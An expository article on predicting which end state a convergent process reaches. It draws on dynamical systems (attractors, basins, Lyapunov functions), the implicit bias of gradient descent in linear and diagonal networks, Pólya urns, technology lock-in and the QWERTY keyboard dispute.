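# Predicting which end state a convergent process reaches: dynamics, evolution and neural networks

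## Why convergence alone does not fix the end state

A process converges when it settles into a final state, as when a marble comes to rest in a dip in a curved track or a neural network's error stops falling during training. Convergence is often easy to observe and sometimes easy to prove, but it only guarantees that the process will stop somewhere. Predicting where usually requires more information, such as the starting point, the noise along the way, or a proof that only one end state is possible. Researchers in dynamical systems theory, evolutionary biology and machine learning all work on this problem, mostly in separate literatures and under different names.

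### States, attractors and basins

The shared vocabulary comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change by a rule. A *state* is a description of the process at one moment that includes everything that determines what happens next under the rule. For a marble rolling through thick honey, the state is one number, its position. Without the honey, the marble's momentum matters, so the state must also include its velocity. A *trajectory* is the path of states that follows from one start. An *end state* is the condition the process stays in once it has settled.

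An *attractor* is a state, or set of states, that the process approaches from a range of starting points and then stays in. Its *basin of attraction* is all the starting points from which the process gets there. Krakovská, Kuehn and Longo (2021), in *Resilience of dynamical systems*, make this precise: an attractor is a closed and bounded set that the motion carries onto itself, and every start within some small distance of the set must approach it as time goes on. The set need not be a single point. One of their examples is a motion in the plane, with distance *r* from the centre and an angle that increases steadily, where

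dr/dt = r(r − 1)(r − 3).

Every trajectory that starts inside radius 3, except at the centre, spirals onto the circle of radius 1 and goes round it forever. A trajectory that starts outside radius 3 goes to infinity, so not every process settles.

In *On the Concept of Attractor*, Milnor (1985) noted that mathematicians had not agreed on a definition of "attractor" and proposed one that requires a positive share of all possible starts to end up there. By that standard, a pencil balanced on its tip is not at an attractor, although the balanced position is an end state for one perfect start. Milnor also proved that if almost every trajectory ends in one of finitely many separate attractors, none of which contains a smaller one, then their basins divide up the whole space apart from a set of zero volume. We can therefore speak of each attractor's share of the starts.

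### Settling, agreeing, and convergent evolution

People use "convergence" to mean either that one run of a process settles into some end state (*convergence within a run*) or that separate runs settle into the same or similar end states (*agreement between runs*). A tossed coin converges only within a run. It always ends up lying on a face, but the initial kick determines which one, as Wagemakers (2025) points out in *The Basins Zoo*.

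Trajectories can also come to agree without any of them settling. In a *contracting* system, the distance between any two trajectories shrinks exponentially. *A state-space characterization of reliability in FitzHugh-Nagumo neurons and networks* (2025) applies this idea to model neurons that receive the same varying input in repeated trials. Under contraction, the effect of the starting condition fades and the responses come to match across trials, though they need not come to rest. *Contraction Analysis of Holomorphic Dynamical Systems via the Intrinsic Kobayashi Metric* (2026) also separates contraction, which is a property of pairs of trajectories, from the existence of a resting point for them to approach.

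In biology, *convergent evolution* means that separate lineages independently evolve similar traits, as sharks and dolphins both evolved streamlined bodies. This sense of convergence is closest to agreement between runs, usually in visible traits, and does not require either lineage to have stopped evolving.

### A quantity that only falls

The standard way to prove that a process settles is to find a *Lyapunov function*, after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. This is a quantity, computed from the state, that falls along every trajectory unless the process is already at rest. For the marble in honey, altitude will do. The cleanest case is a gradient system, in which the state always moves in the direction that lowers some function V fastest:

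dx/dt = −∇V(x).

Rauch's *Gradient Systems* uses the chain rule to show that dV/dt = ∇V · dx/dt = −|∇V|². This is never positive, so V never increases, and it is constant only at an equilibrium, where the gradient is zero.

Suppose the trajectory stays in a bounded region. V keeps falling but cannot drop below its minimum there, so it levels off at some value. Consider any point that the trajectory keeps returning arbitrarily close to. If that point were not an equilibrium, V would fall below the level value along a trajectory starting there, and also along the original trajectory once it passed close enough. That contradicts the levelling off, so every such point is an equilibrium. If the equilibria are isolated from one another, the trajectory must converge to just one of them.

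The convergence proof uses only the fact that V falls, so it doesn't determine which end state the process reaches. It applies equally to a landscape with one valley and a landscape with fifty. Rauch illustrates this with two bowls of unequal depth and a saddle between them. A trajectory that starts in either bowl, below the height of the saddle, goes to the bottom of that bowl, even if the other bowl is deeper.

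### The example dx/dt = x − x³

The smallest useful example has one variable:

dx/dt = x − x³.

The equation dx/dt = x − x³ is the r = 1 case of dx/dt = rx − x³, which Rothman (2022), in *Nonlinear Dynamics*, uses for systems with left-right symmetry, such as a loaded beam that can buckle to either side. The right-hand side is zero at −1, 0 and +1. At x = 0.5 it equals 0.375, so x rises. At x = 2 it equals −6, so x falls. Every positive start therefore ends at +1 and, by symmetry, every negative start ends at −1. A start at exactly 0 stays there, but any small displacement from 0 grows at first like eᵗ.

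One can also solve the equation outright. From a start x₀,

x(t) = x₀eᵗ / √(1 + x₀²(e²ᵗ − 1)),

and the sign of x(t) is the sign of x₀ for all time. Starts at 0.001 and −0.001 lie almost on top of each other and end two units apart. The Lyapunov function is V(x) = −x²/2 + x⁴/4, and its value is −1/4 at both +1 and −1. So even someone who knew the final value of V exactly could not say which end the process had reached.

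Now suppose we draw the starting point uniformly from the interval from −1 to 3. Three quarters of that interval is positive, so the chance of ending at +1 is 75% and the chance of ending at −1 is 25%. The chance of starting at exactly 0 is zero. If we draw from −1 to 1 instead, the chances of ending at +1 and −1 are equal, even though the equation is the same. The chances therefore depend on both the equation and the distribution of starting points.

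### Basin volume as a probability

*How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm* (Menck, Heitzig and colleagues, 2013) turned this calculation into a general measure. The *basin stability* of an attractor is the probability that a random start, or a random push away from the attractor, puts the process in its basin. The estimate is the share of N randomly drawn starts that reach the attractor when each is run until it settles. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (Schultz, Menck and colleagues, 2016) gives its standard error as √(S(1 − S)/N), where S is the true share, regardless of the number of variables. With 500 draws, the standard error for the 75% above would be about two percentage points.

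Mapping the basins takes far more computing resources than sampling starting points. *Effortless estimation of basins of attraction* (Datseris and Wagemakers, 2021) presents an algorithm that labels every cell of a grid with the attractor it leads to. The paper reports that a grid with ten variables and 21 points for each, or about 17 trillion cells, already exceeds a desktop computer's memory. Sampling estimates the share of starting points that reach each attractor, but it doesn't identify the end state of any particular run.

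How firmly an end state holds against small disturbances can be a very poor guide to the share of starting points that lead to it. Menck and colleagues use a simple model of the Amazon in which forest cover regrows above a critical threshold and dies away below it, so the two end states are forest and savanna. As the climate dries, the threshold rises and the forest's basin, the range of starting cover that leads to forest, shrinks. But the forest recovers from slight damage at exactly the same speed until the forest state vanishes.

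### What can settle the question

The simplest way to predict the end state is to prove that only one exists. In the logistic model of population growth, dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), Rothman shows that every positive population ends at the carrying capacity K, so the starting population affects only the path to K. Contraction, in which the distance between any two trajectories shrinks, gives a more general proof. It rules out two different resting points, because both would have to stay where they are while the distance between them shrank. *Differential positivity characterizes one-dimensional normally hyperbolic attractors* (2015) shows that a resting point exists by using the Banach fixed-point theorem, by which a map that shrinks all distances in a space without gaps has exactly one fixed point.

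A system with a unique global attractor can still have more than one end state. Krakovská and colleagues define the *global attractor* as a compact set that attracts every bounded set of starting points. For dx/dt = x − x³, that set is the whole interval from −1 to +1, which contains both stable end states, −1 and +1.

When a process has several possible end states, we can predict from its starting point which one it will reach if we also know where the basins lie. In the example, the sign of the starting value is enough. In general, we must measure the starting point with an error smaller than its distance from the nearest basin boundary, and in some systems the basins are so finely mixed that no realistic measurement is precise enough.

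A conserved quantity can determine the end state without full knowledge of the starting state. Suppose two connected water tanks have levels x and y, where dx/dt = y − x and dy/dt = x − y. The sum x + y stays constant while the difference dies away, so both levels end at half the original total. There are infinitely many possible end states, and the total determines which one is reached, however the water was split at the start. Conservation can also prevent a system from settling at all. *Conservative and gradient systems* describes the frictionless Duffing oscillator, which keeps its energy and so stays on one energy curve forever. Krakovská and colleagues add friction, which makes the points ±1 attractors. The energy then drains away and no longer identifies where the trajectory ends.

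Random noise makes the end state depend less on the starting point. In the x − x³ example, a trajectory resting at +1 has to climb a barrier of height 1/4 in V to cross to the other side. The physicist Hendrik Kramers showed that, under weak, continual noise, the average wait before a crossing grows exponentially with the barrier height divided by the noise strength. The starting point therefore determines the outcome on short timescales but hardly matters on extremely long ones, when the depth and width of the wells determine how much time the process spends in each. Rare large kicks need a different calculation, and *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017) works out how rare they must be for basin stability to give the chance of escape. If each kick leaves the process in its basin with probability 0.98, and the process has time to settle again before the next one, it stays in the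 basin through 50 kicks with a probability of about 36%. In other processes, early random events determine where the run settles.

The last item is which variants arise and in what order. The equations above allow movement in any direction at any moment, but in evolution a variant cannot spread before it has arisen. If two variants exclude each other, the one that arises first may win for that reason alone.

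### Coarse and fine outcomes

How much of this information a forecaster needs depends on the *level of description*, meaning how finely we tell end states apart. In the earlier example, dx/dt = x − x³, suppose we record only the square, u = x². Then du/dt = 2u(1 − u), which is the logistic equation with carrying capacity 1. If we know only that x doesn't start at zero, we can predict that it will end at distance 1 from zero. To predict whether it ends at 1 or −1, we also need to know the sign of its starting value, even though the process is the same.

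How finely to distinguish end states is partly the observer's choice. Wagemakers asks researchers to state a criterion that separates the classes of behaviour before they call a system multistable (able to end in several ways). In the Lorenz-84 model of atmospheric circulation, Datseris and Wagemakers found three attractors, with basins taking up about 55%, 20% and 25% of the region they searched. They used a grid with 100 points per dimension. With a coarser grid, they would have counted two of the attractors as one because the two lie so close together.

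A coarse forecast can also predict what share of many runs will reach each end state. Schultz and colleagues simulated a driven pendulum whose basin boundaries are fractal, meaning intricate at every magnification. When they varied the numerical precision, some of 50 fixed starting points switched end states, but the basin shares estimated from 1,000 random starting points mostly stayed within one standard error. The shares are easy to forecast in this system even though a single run is hard to forecast. This holds at least when the basins have solid interiors; in a system whose basins lacked them, the estimated shares changed by up to half.

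### Evolution and network training in brief

In evolution, the state is the genetic make-up of a population. *Mutation* randomly changes the genotype, the genetic sequence an organism carries. *Selection* makes a variant more common if its carriers leave more offspring. *Drift* is the random change in a variant's frequency that occurs because a population is finite. A *fitness landscape* assigns each genotype its reproductive success, and its local maxima are *peaks*. If drift is negligible and each beneficial mutation spreads before the next one arises, the population climbs this landscape one mutation at a time, until no single mutation would increase its fitness. Fitness is then a Lyapunov function with its sign reversed so, as before, we can conclude that the population ends on a peak, but not which one.

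Chance largely determines which beneficial mutation spreads first. By J. B. S. Haldane's approximation, a new mutation that raises reproductive success by 1% has only about a 2% chance of spreading through a large population, because most new mutations disappear by accident while they are still rare. Under *epistasis*, where the effect of a mutation depends on which others are present, the first mutation to spread also changes how much later ones help or harm reproductive success.

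A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its *parameters*. The *loss* measures how badly its outputs fit the training data. *Gradient descent* lowers the loss by repeated small steps,

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ),

where θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size. This is Rauch's steepest descent in discrete steps, and with small enough steps the loss itself is a Lyapunov function. In practice engineers usually compute each step from a random batch of the data, which adds noise. The *initialisation* is the set of parameter values from which training starts, and the *random seed* is the number that fixes the random choices of a run, such as the initialisation and the order of the data.

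Comparing two trained networks by their parameters, their outputs or their *representations* (the vectors of internal activity they assign to each input) can give completely different answers. Swapping two internal units of a network, along with all their connections, changes the parameter list but leaves every output the same. A layer of 100 units can be reordered in 100 factorial ways, a number with 158 digits, so two runs may end far apart in their parameters and still compute the same function.

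## Linear regression with more parameters than data

In linear regression, we can calculate gradient descent's end state before running it, even when infinitely many end states are possible. A linear model predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the products, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error on the data. If there are fewer data points than weights, infinitely many sets of weights usually fit the data exactly.

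Suppose we have one data point, with inputs (1, 2) and target 2. The model fits it whenever

w₁ + 2w₂ = 2,

which is a line through (2, 0) and (0, 1). The loss is zero everywhere on this line, so its final value doesn't tell us where a run will end. Researchers use the term *implicit bias* for the tendency of a training algorithm to pick certain solutions among the many that fit equally well. The bias is implicit because no term in the loss rewards those solutions.

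### Why gradient descent ends at the closest solution

The model's error is r = w₁ + 2w₂ − 2, and the loss is r²/2. The gradient is r·(1, 2), so every step moves the weights parallel to (1, 2). No step changes the component perpendicular to that direction, which is proportional to 2w₁ − w₂. This quantity is conserved, like the total in the two water tanks, so its starting value determines which point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 2 the weights reach.

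If the run starts at (0, 0), 2w₁ − w₂ stays at 0, so the run ends at (0.4, 0.8), the only exact solution with that value. If it starts at (1, 0), 2w₁ − w₂ stays at 2, and the run ends at (1.2, 0.4). A step size of 0.1 halves the error at every step, so from (0, 0) the weights go to (0.2, 0.4), then (0.3, 0.6). A step size of 0.2 reaches an exact solution in one step. Above 0.4, the error grows and the run does not converge.

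The same argument works for any number of data points. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, point out that the gradient is always a weighted sum of the data vectors, so the total movement away from the start lies in their span (the set of all such sums). Now compare the end state with any other exact solution. Both give the same prediction on every data point, so the difference between them is at right angles to every data vector, and therefore to the total movement. By Pythagoras,

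|other solution − start|² = |other solution − end state|² + |end state − start|².

The other solution is therefore farther from the start than the end state is. Gradient descent ends at the exact solution closest to where it began. If it begins at zero, that is the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights.

The theorem assumes that an exact solution exists and that the run reaches one. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) gives a sufficient condition on the step size. In our example, steps of at most 0.2 are enough, provided they don't shrink towards zero.

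Under those conditions, neither the step size nor the use of random batches, known as *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), affects the end state. A batch gradient is still a sum of data vectors, so the noise changes the path without changing the conserved component. Two runs with the same start but different data orders end at exactly the same weights, unlike runs with the continual noise that can push a process over a barrier. Gunasekar and colleagues extend the result to methods with momentum, in which each step also repeats part of the previous one, if they start from zero.

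Azizan and Hassibi (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent*, prove the result for SGD in another way. If a step of size η uses a data point x on which the error is e, the squared distance from the weights to *every* exact solution falls by the same amount,

η(2 − η|x|²)e².

The solution that was closest at the start therefore stays closest throughout. In the example, one step of size 0.2 from (0, 0) reduces the squared distance to each solution by 0.8, from 0.8 to 0 for (0.4, 0.8), from 1 to 0.2 for (0, 1), and from 4 to 3.2 for (2, 0). The identity also proves that the run converges if the fixed step size is small enough, because the squared distances can't fall below zero and so the errors must approach zero. If no exact solution exists, SGD with a fixed step size can't settle, because some data point will always move the weights.

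The choice of algorithm does affect the end state. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step. In our example, that weight is always w₂, so coordinate descent starting from (0, 0) ends at (0, 1) instead of (0.4, 0.8). For some other variants of gradient descent, Gunasekar and colleagues show that even the step size changes the end state.

### The same model with different parameters

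We can also change the end state by writing the same model differently. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, replace each weight by a difference of squares,

wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²,

and train the u's and v's. The model still computes only linear functions of its inputs, and the exact solutions still form the same line. It is a kind of *diagonal linear network*, a neural network without nonlinearities in which each input has its own separate chain of parameters.

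Let every uᵢ and vᵢ start at the same value α, the initial scale. Both weights then start at zero, whatever α is. With steps so small that we can treat time as continuous (*gradient flow*), the chain rule gives

duᵢ/dt = −2r xᵢuᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = 2r xᵢvᵢ.

Each parameter now changes at a rate proportional to its own size, like money earning compound interest. The product uᵢvᵢ never changes, because one factor grows exactly as fast as the other shrinks, so it keeps its starting value α². Solving the equations for our data point gives

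w₁ = 2α² sinh(z) and w₂ = 2α² sinh(2z),

where sinh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/2 and z rises from 0 until w₁ + 2w₂ = 2.

If α is large, a small z is enough to fit the data. For small z, sinh(z) is nearly equal to z, so w₂ is about twice w₁ and the run ends near (0.4, 0.8), just as ordinary gradient descent does. If α is small, z has to become large to fit the data. e²ᶻ is then far bigger than eᶻ, so w₂ accounts for nearly all of the fit and the run ends near (0, 1). The end state is about (0.394, 0.803) for α = 1, (0.097, 0.952) for α = 0.1 and (0.010, 0.995) for α = 0.01.

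The point (0.4, 0.8) has the smallest sum of squares on the line, 0.8. The point (0, 1) has the smallest sum of absolute values, 1, compared with 1.2 for (0.4, 0.8). Woodworth and colleagues prove that, for every positive α, gradient flow from this start ends at the exact solution that minimises

Q(w) = α² Σ q(wᵢ/α²), where q(s) = 2 − √(4 + s²) + s·arcsinh(s/2),

as long as it reaches an exact solution. Near zero, q(s) is close to s²/4, which gives the sum of squares when α is large. Far from zero, it grows like |s| log |s|, which is nearly proportional to |s| and gives the sum of absolute values when α is small.

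All of these runs start with w = (0, 0), so they compute the same function at first, but they end up computing different ones. To predict where a run ends, we therefore need to know the conserved products uᵢvᵢ as well as w. We can't work out these products from the model's initial predictions.

The difference matters for prediction on new data. Suppose only k of d inputs affect the target, where k is much smaller than d. Woodworth and colleagues note that the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values can predict well from a number of data points roughly proportional to k log d. The solution with the smallest sum of squares needs a number proportional to d.

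Woodworth and colleagues find that a moderately large α is enough to approximate the solution with the smallest sum of squares, while approximating the one with the smallest sum of absolute values can require an exponentially small α. Our example is an easy case because one input is twice the other. If we change the inputs to (1, 1.1) and keep the target at 2, the two weights grow at nearly the same rate, and α has to be about 5 × 10⁻¹³ for w₁ to end as low as 0.01. The small-scale limit may therefore predict poorly for a network with an ordinary small initialisation, but the formula with the actual α remains exact for gradient flow.

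### The shape of the start, step size and noise

The relative sizes of the starting parameters, called the initialization's shape, also matter. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) reports that an extreme enough shape can keep a diagonal network from reaching the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, even when the overall scale of the starting parameters is very small.

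With three or more layers, the direction of the starting parameters can affect the end state even as their scale goes to zero. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies weights of the form wᵢ = aᵢbᵢcᵢ. Gradient flow conserves the differences aᵢ² − cᵢ² and bᵢ² − cᵢ². While all the weights are tiny, each one grows at a speed set by how strongly its input correlates with the target, and it must cover a distance set by its starting direction. The weight with the shortest travel time, distance divided by speed, becomes noticeable first. Zhao and colleagues prove that gradient flow ends at a solution with the smallest *weighted* sum of absolute values, with the distances as the weighting factors. The proof excludes ties, such as two weights becoming noticeable at the same moment.

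In our example, w₂ grows twice as fast as w₁ because its input is twice as large. If w₂'s distance is less than twice w₁'s, w₂ arrives first and the run ends at (0, 1). If it is more than twice w₁'s, w₁ arrives first and the run ends at (2, 0). We need to know the starting direction to predict the end state, however small the starting values are.

Real training takes steps of finite size, and these break the conservation law. In the model with wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², one step multiplies uᵢ by 1 − 2ηr xᵢ and vᵢ by 1 + 2ηr xᵢ, where η is the step size. It therefore multiplies their product by

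1 − 4η²r²xᵢ².

Unless the steps are very large, each one shrinks the product a little, as if the run had started from a smaller α. In our example, the product shrinks more for w₂ than for w₁ because x₂ is larger.

*Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2021) studies the effect of noise using a continuous-time model of SGD. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) analyses the actual algorithm in two-layer networks. It proves that, apart from a small correction, a run that converges to an exact solution ends where gradient flow would end from a smaller "effective" initialisation. Larger steps and smaller batches both make this effective initialisation smaller.

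Whether more shrinkage favours solutions with few nonzero weights depends on how it is spread over the weights. Even and colleagues compared SGD with full-batch gradient descent on a problem with 20 data points and 30 inputs, only three of which affected the target. As they increased the step size, error on new data fell for SGD but rose for full-batch gradient descent. In full-batch training, the shrinkage falls mostly on the weights that the true solution needs, and a smaller effective start penalises those weights more heavily. With one data point per batch, SGD spreads the shrinkage almost evenly over all the weights.

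This theorem is of limited use for forecasting because the effective initialisation depends on every gradient along the run, and in general we have to do the training to find it. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut partly solve this problem for diagonal networks of any depth by showing that the shift in the effective initialisation is at most proportional to the largest step size. For small steps, we can therefore use the gradient-flow answer as a forecast and bound how far the effective initialisation has moved. An earlier approach to deep diagonal networks needed exponentially small steps. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut's proof still requires an exact solution, a limit on the step size and layers that start with identical values.

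### Classification, where the start stops mattering

In classification, the model predicts a category instead of a number. With two categories, the prediction depends only on the sign of the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. The data are *linearly separable* if some set of weights gives every data point the correct sign. The usual loss, the logistic loss, approaches zero as the correct predictions become more confident, but never reaches it. Doubling a set of weights that separates the data always lowers the loss, so the weights grow forever. Their direction can still converge, and it alone determines the predicted categories.

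If the same data point, (1, 2), is labeled positive, each step still moves the weights along (1, 2), so 2w₁ − w₂ is still conserved. Starting from (1, 0), the weights have the form (1 + s, 2s), where s now grows without limit. At s = 10 they are (11, 20), and as s grows their direction approaches that of (1, 2), as it would from any other start. The conserved component stays the same size but becomes negligible compared with the length of the weight vector.

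Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove the general result that, from any start, the direction of the weights tends to that of the *maximum-margin separator*, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest data points. A data point's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as the model becomes more confident about it, so the points closest to the boundary eventually dominate the gradient. The direction of the weights then approaches a sum of those points alone, with no negative coefficients, which is the condition for the maximum margin.

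The theorem holds for linear models trained by gradient descent on separable data, using a smooth loss with an exponential tail and a small enough fixed step size. Soudry and colleagues warn that changing the algorithm changes the bias.

The direction also converges extremely slowly. After t steps, the loss is roughly proportional to 1/t, but for almost every dataset the error in the direction shrinks only like 1/log t. Halving that error requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. The result of a run of realistic length can therefore still depend visibly on where it started.

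### How far the results reach towards deep networks

A weaker form of the maximum-margin result holds for *homogeneous* networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. According to *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026), Lyu and Li proved in 2019 that any direction such a network's parameters approach under gradient descent satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. Several directions can satisfy those conditions, including some without the largest margin, so the theorem doesn't establish whether a deep network's end state depends on its start. There is also some experimental support for the result. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to do machine-learning research, cites Lyu and Li's finding that margins kept growing after training error reached zero in networks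 trained on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR.

For squared error, the closest-solution theorem carries over best to very wide networks. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (Min, Tarmoun and colleagues, 2021) studies two-layer linear networks in which every input connects to every hidden unit. As in plain regression, the part of the first layer outside the span of the data never changes. If the hidden layer is wide and the random starting values have a suitable scale, this part has little effect on the network's output, and with high probability training ends near the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Runs from different random starts therefore end with nearly the same function, even though their parameters differ.

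Nonlinear networks can also behave like linear regression if their parameters move so little that a linear approximation around the start remains accurate. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) explain in their survey *Deep learning* that wide two-layer networks with a large initialisation meet this condition, but that a smaller and perhaps more realistic initialisation leads to essentially different behaviour. Woodworth and colleagues saw a qualitatively similar change with initial scale in experiments on nonlinear networks, but had an exact formula for the end state only in the diagonal models. The 2026 theorems of Zhao and colleagues and of Bartolomaeus and Rauhut cover deeper networks, more general starts and finite steps, but they too apply only to networks that compute linear functions.

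## Processes steered by chance: urns and coordination games

In linear regression, random batches change the path of a run but not its end state. Chance has more influence on the processes in this section. In Pólya's urn, the first few random draws largely settle the outcome. In a coordination game where players occasionally make random mistakes, the mistakes never stop, and over a long enough time they erase the influence of the starting state.

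### Pólya's urn

An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it along with another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) notes that this urn began as a model of contagion, in which each case makes the next more likely.

Suppose the urn holds N balls and a share x of them is red. The next ball added is red with probability x, so the expected share after the draw is (xN + x)/(N + 1), which equals x. The share of red is therefore a *martingale*, a process whose expected next value always equals its present value. A martingale that stays within fixed bounds converges with probability one, so the share of red must settle. As *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) explains, the limit is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so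 a final share between 10% and 20% is as likely as one between 50% and 60%.

We can see where the uniform distribution comes from by counting. The sequence red-red-blue has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. Red-blue-red and blue-red-red each have probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. The probability of two reds in three draws is therefore 3 × 1/12 = 1/4. The same calculation gives 1/4 for no reds, one red and three reds. In general, after n draws, each possible number of reds has probability 1/(n + 1).

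So every run converges, but before the first draw we have no reason to expect one final share of red over another. The forecast improves quickly once the draws begin. After 8 red and 2 blue draws, the urn holds 9 red balls and 3 blue ones, and the final share of red follows a Beta(9, 3) distribution, whose density is proportional to x⁸(1 − x)². Its mean is 9/12 = 0.75. The final share has a 95% chance of being between about 0.48 and 0.94, and a 97% chance of being above one half. After 80 red and 20 blue draws, the mean is 0.79 and the standard deviation has fallen from 0.12 to 0.04.

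This is *path dependence*, meaning that the end state depends on the order or outcome of earlier events. In this urn, only the number of each colour drawn matters, so 8 reds and 2 blues give the same forecast in any order. Early draws matter most. The expected final share of red is 2/3 if the first ball drawn is red and 1/3 if it is blue. By the hundredth draw, drawing red instead of blue changes the expected share by less than one percentage point. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, even the first draws have little effect, and nearly all runs end with between 43% and 57% red.

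A record of events may not be enough to diagnose path dependence. Suppose we choose a number p uniformly between 0 and 1, then repeatedly toss a coin that comes up red with probability p. This produces every sequence with the same probability as the urn does, so we can't tell from the draws alone whether early accidents created the final share or whether it was fixed before the first draw. To find out, we would have to interfere, for instance by adding ten red balls, which would change the urn's later draws but not the coin's tosses. According to *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, Bayesian statisticians use the urn to describe an observer learning about the next draw, which doesn't require anything in the world to be changing.

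### When one colour takes over

Other rules for adding balls give very different end states. Let f(x) be the probability that the next ball added is red when the share of red is x. The expected change in the share is then

(f(x) − x)/(N + 1).

In Pólya's urn f(x) = x, so the expected change in the share is zero everywhere. If we instead add a ball of the opposite colour to the one drawn, f(x) = 1 − x. The share then tends to rise when it is below one half and fall when it is above, so every run converges to one half, whatever the early draws.

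Now suppose the probability of drawing a colour is proportional to the *square* of its number of balls. With 2 red and 1 blue, the chance of red is 4/5 instead of 2/3. Red's share tends to move away from one half and eventually approaches 0 or 1.

*Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* gives the general condition for one colour to take over, using a construction it credits to Rubin. Let W(n) be the weight of a colour that has n balls. If the infinite sum 1/W(1) + 1/W(2) + … is finite, only one colour is drawn from some point on. Suppose each colour has its own clock, which rings when the colour gains a ball, and the wait for the next ball is random with an average of 1/W(n). The order of the rings then reproduces the draws from the urn. If the sum is finite, each colour would collect infinitely many balls in a finite time, and when the first colour does so, the other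 has only finitely many. When W(n) = n², the sum is about 1.64, so one colour takes over. In Pólya's urn, W(n) = n and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so both colours keep appearing.

If the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls, an urn that starts with one ball of each colour has a 54% chance that every later draw matches the first, compared with zero in Pólya's urn. Under the squared rule, one colour is certain to take over, but before the first draw the two colours are equally likely to do so.

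### Competing technologies

*A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) covers applications of such urns in statistics, biology and economics. The best-known economic application concerns *increasing returns*, where a product becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of track gauge, which is more valuable to a railway when more of its connecting lines use the same one. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* recounts that Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 that such a market would go to whichever firm got a good start. This left open which firm that would be.

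*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models competition between two technologies as a random process. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Some naturally prefer technology A and others prefer B, and each adoption makes that technology more attractive to later buyers.

Suppose buyers choose between technologies A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, and each values their favourite at 2.5 points more than the alternative. Every earlier adoption of a technology adds 1 point to its value. As long as neither technology is 3 adoptions ahead, everyone buys their favourite, so each adoption is equally likely to go to A or B. Once one technology is 3 ahead, everyone buys it, and its lead can only grow. Arthur calls this *lock-in*. If the technologies start level, each wins with probability 1/2, and lock-in takes 9 adoptions on average. A technology that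 is 1 ahead wins with probability 2/3, and one that is 2 ahead wins with probability 5/6.

To predict which product wins, we therefore need to know the order in which the first few buyers arrived, even if we know everything else about the buyers and the products. Arthur calls the process *non-ergodic*, meaning that small early events don't always average out.

The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose the buyers are the same, but each adoption of B adds 2 points while each adoption of A still adds 1. If the first three buyers all prefer A, which happens one time in eight, the fourth gets 3 points from A's adoptions and at most 2.5 from B, so everyone chooses A from then on. After a hundred adoptions, A gives buyers about 100 points, while B would have given them about 200, even though each buyer made the better choice at the time. Foresight doesn't necessarily help. Arthur (1989),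 in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, finds that rational expectations about what later buyers will choose can make lock-in more likely.

### The QWERTY dispute

The standard real-world example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged an alphabetical keyboard by trial and error to stop the typebars from clashing. The arms maker E. Remington and Sons took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival machines without typebars did not need the layout. One competitor, the "Ideal" keyboard, had the letters DHIATENSOR in its home row, enough to write over 70% of English words.

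David argues that touch typing made QWERTY the standard. Touch typing appeared late in the 1880s and was adapted to Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the beginning. Employers wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout employers had. Retraining a typist was expensive, but a manufacturer could change its keys cheaply, so by about 1905 the main rival manufacturers were offering QWERTY too. David compares this process to a generalised Pólya urn, in which each typist who chooses QWERTY makes the next more likely to do so.

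David also claims that the industry standardised on "the wrong system". He points to the rival layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932, and reports that US Navy experiments in the 1940s found that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work. *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a page that favours the layout, describes a 1944 Navy study of fourteen typists. They needed an average of 52 hours to regain their old speeds, and by the end they typed 74% faster than they had on QWERTY. But this figure compares the typists with their own earlier speeds, so some of the gain could have come from the extra practice, which might have helped on any keyboard.

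Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed typing experiments and other records and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. Their side gained further support from a 2009 laboratory experiment, described in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stuck with an inferior product and found none.

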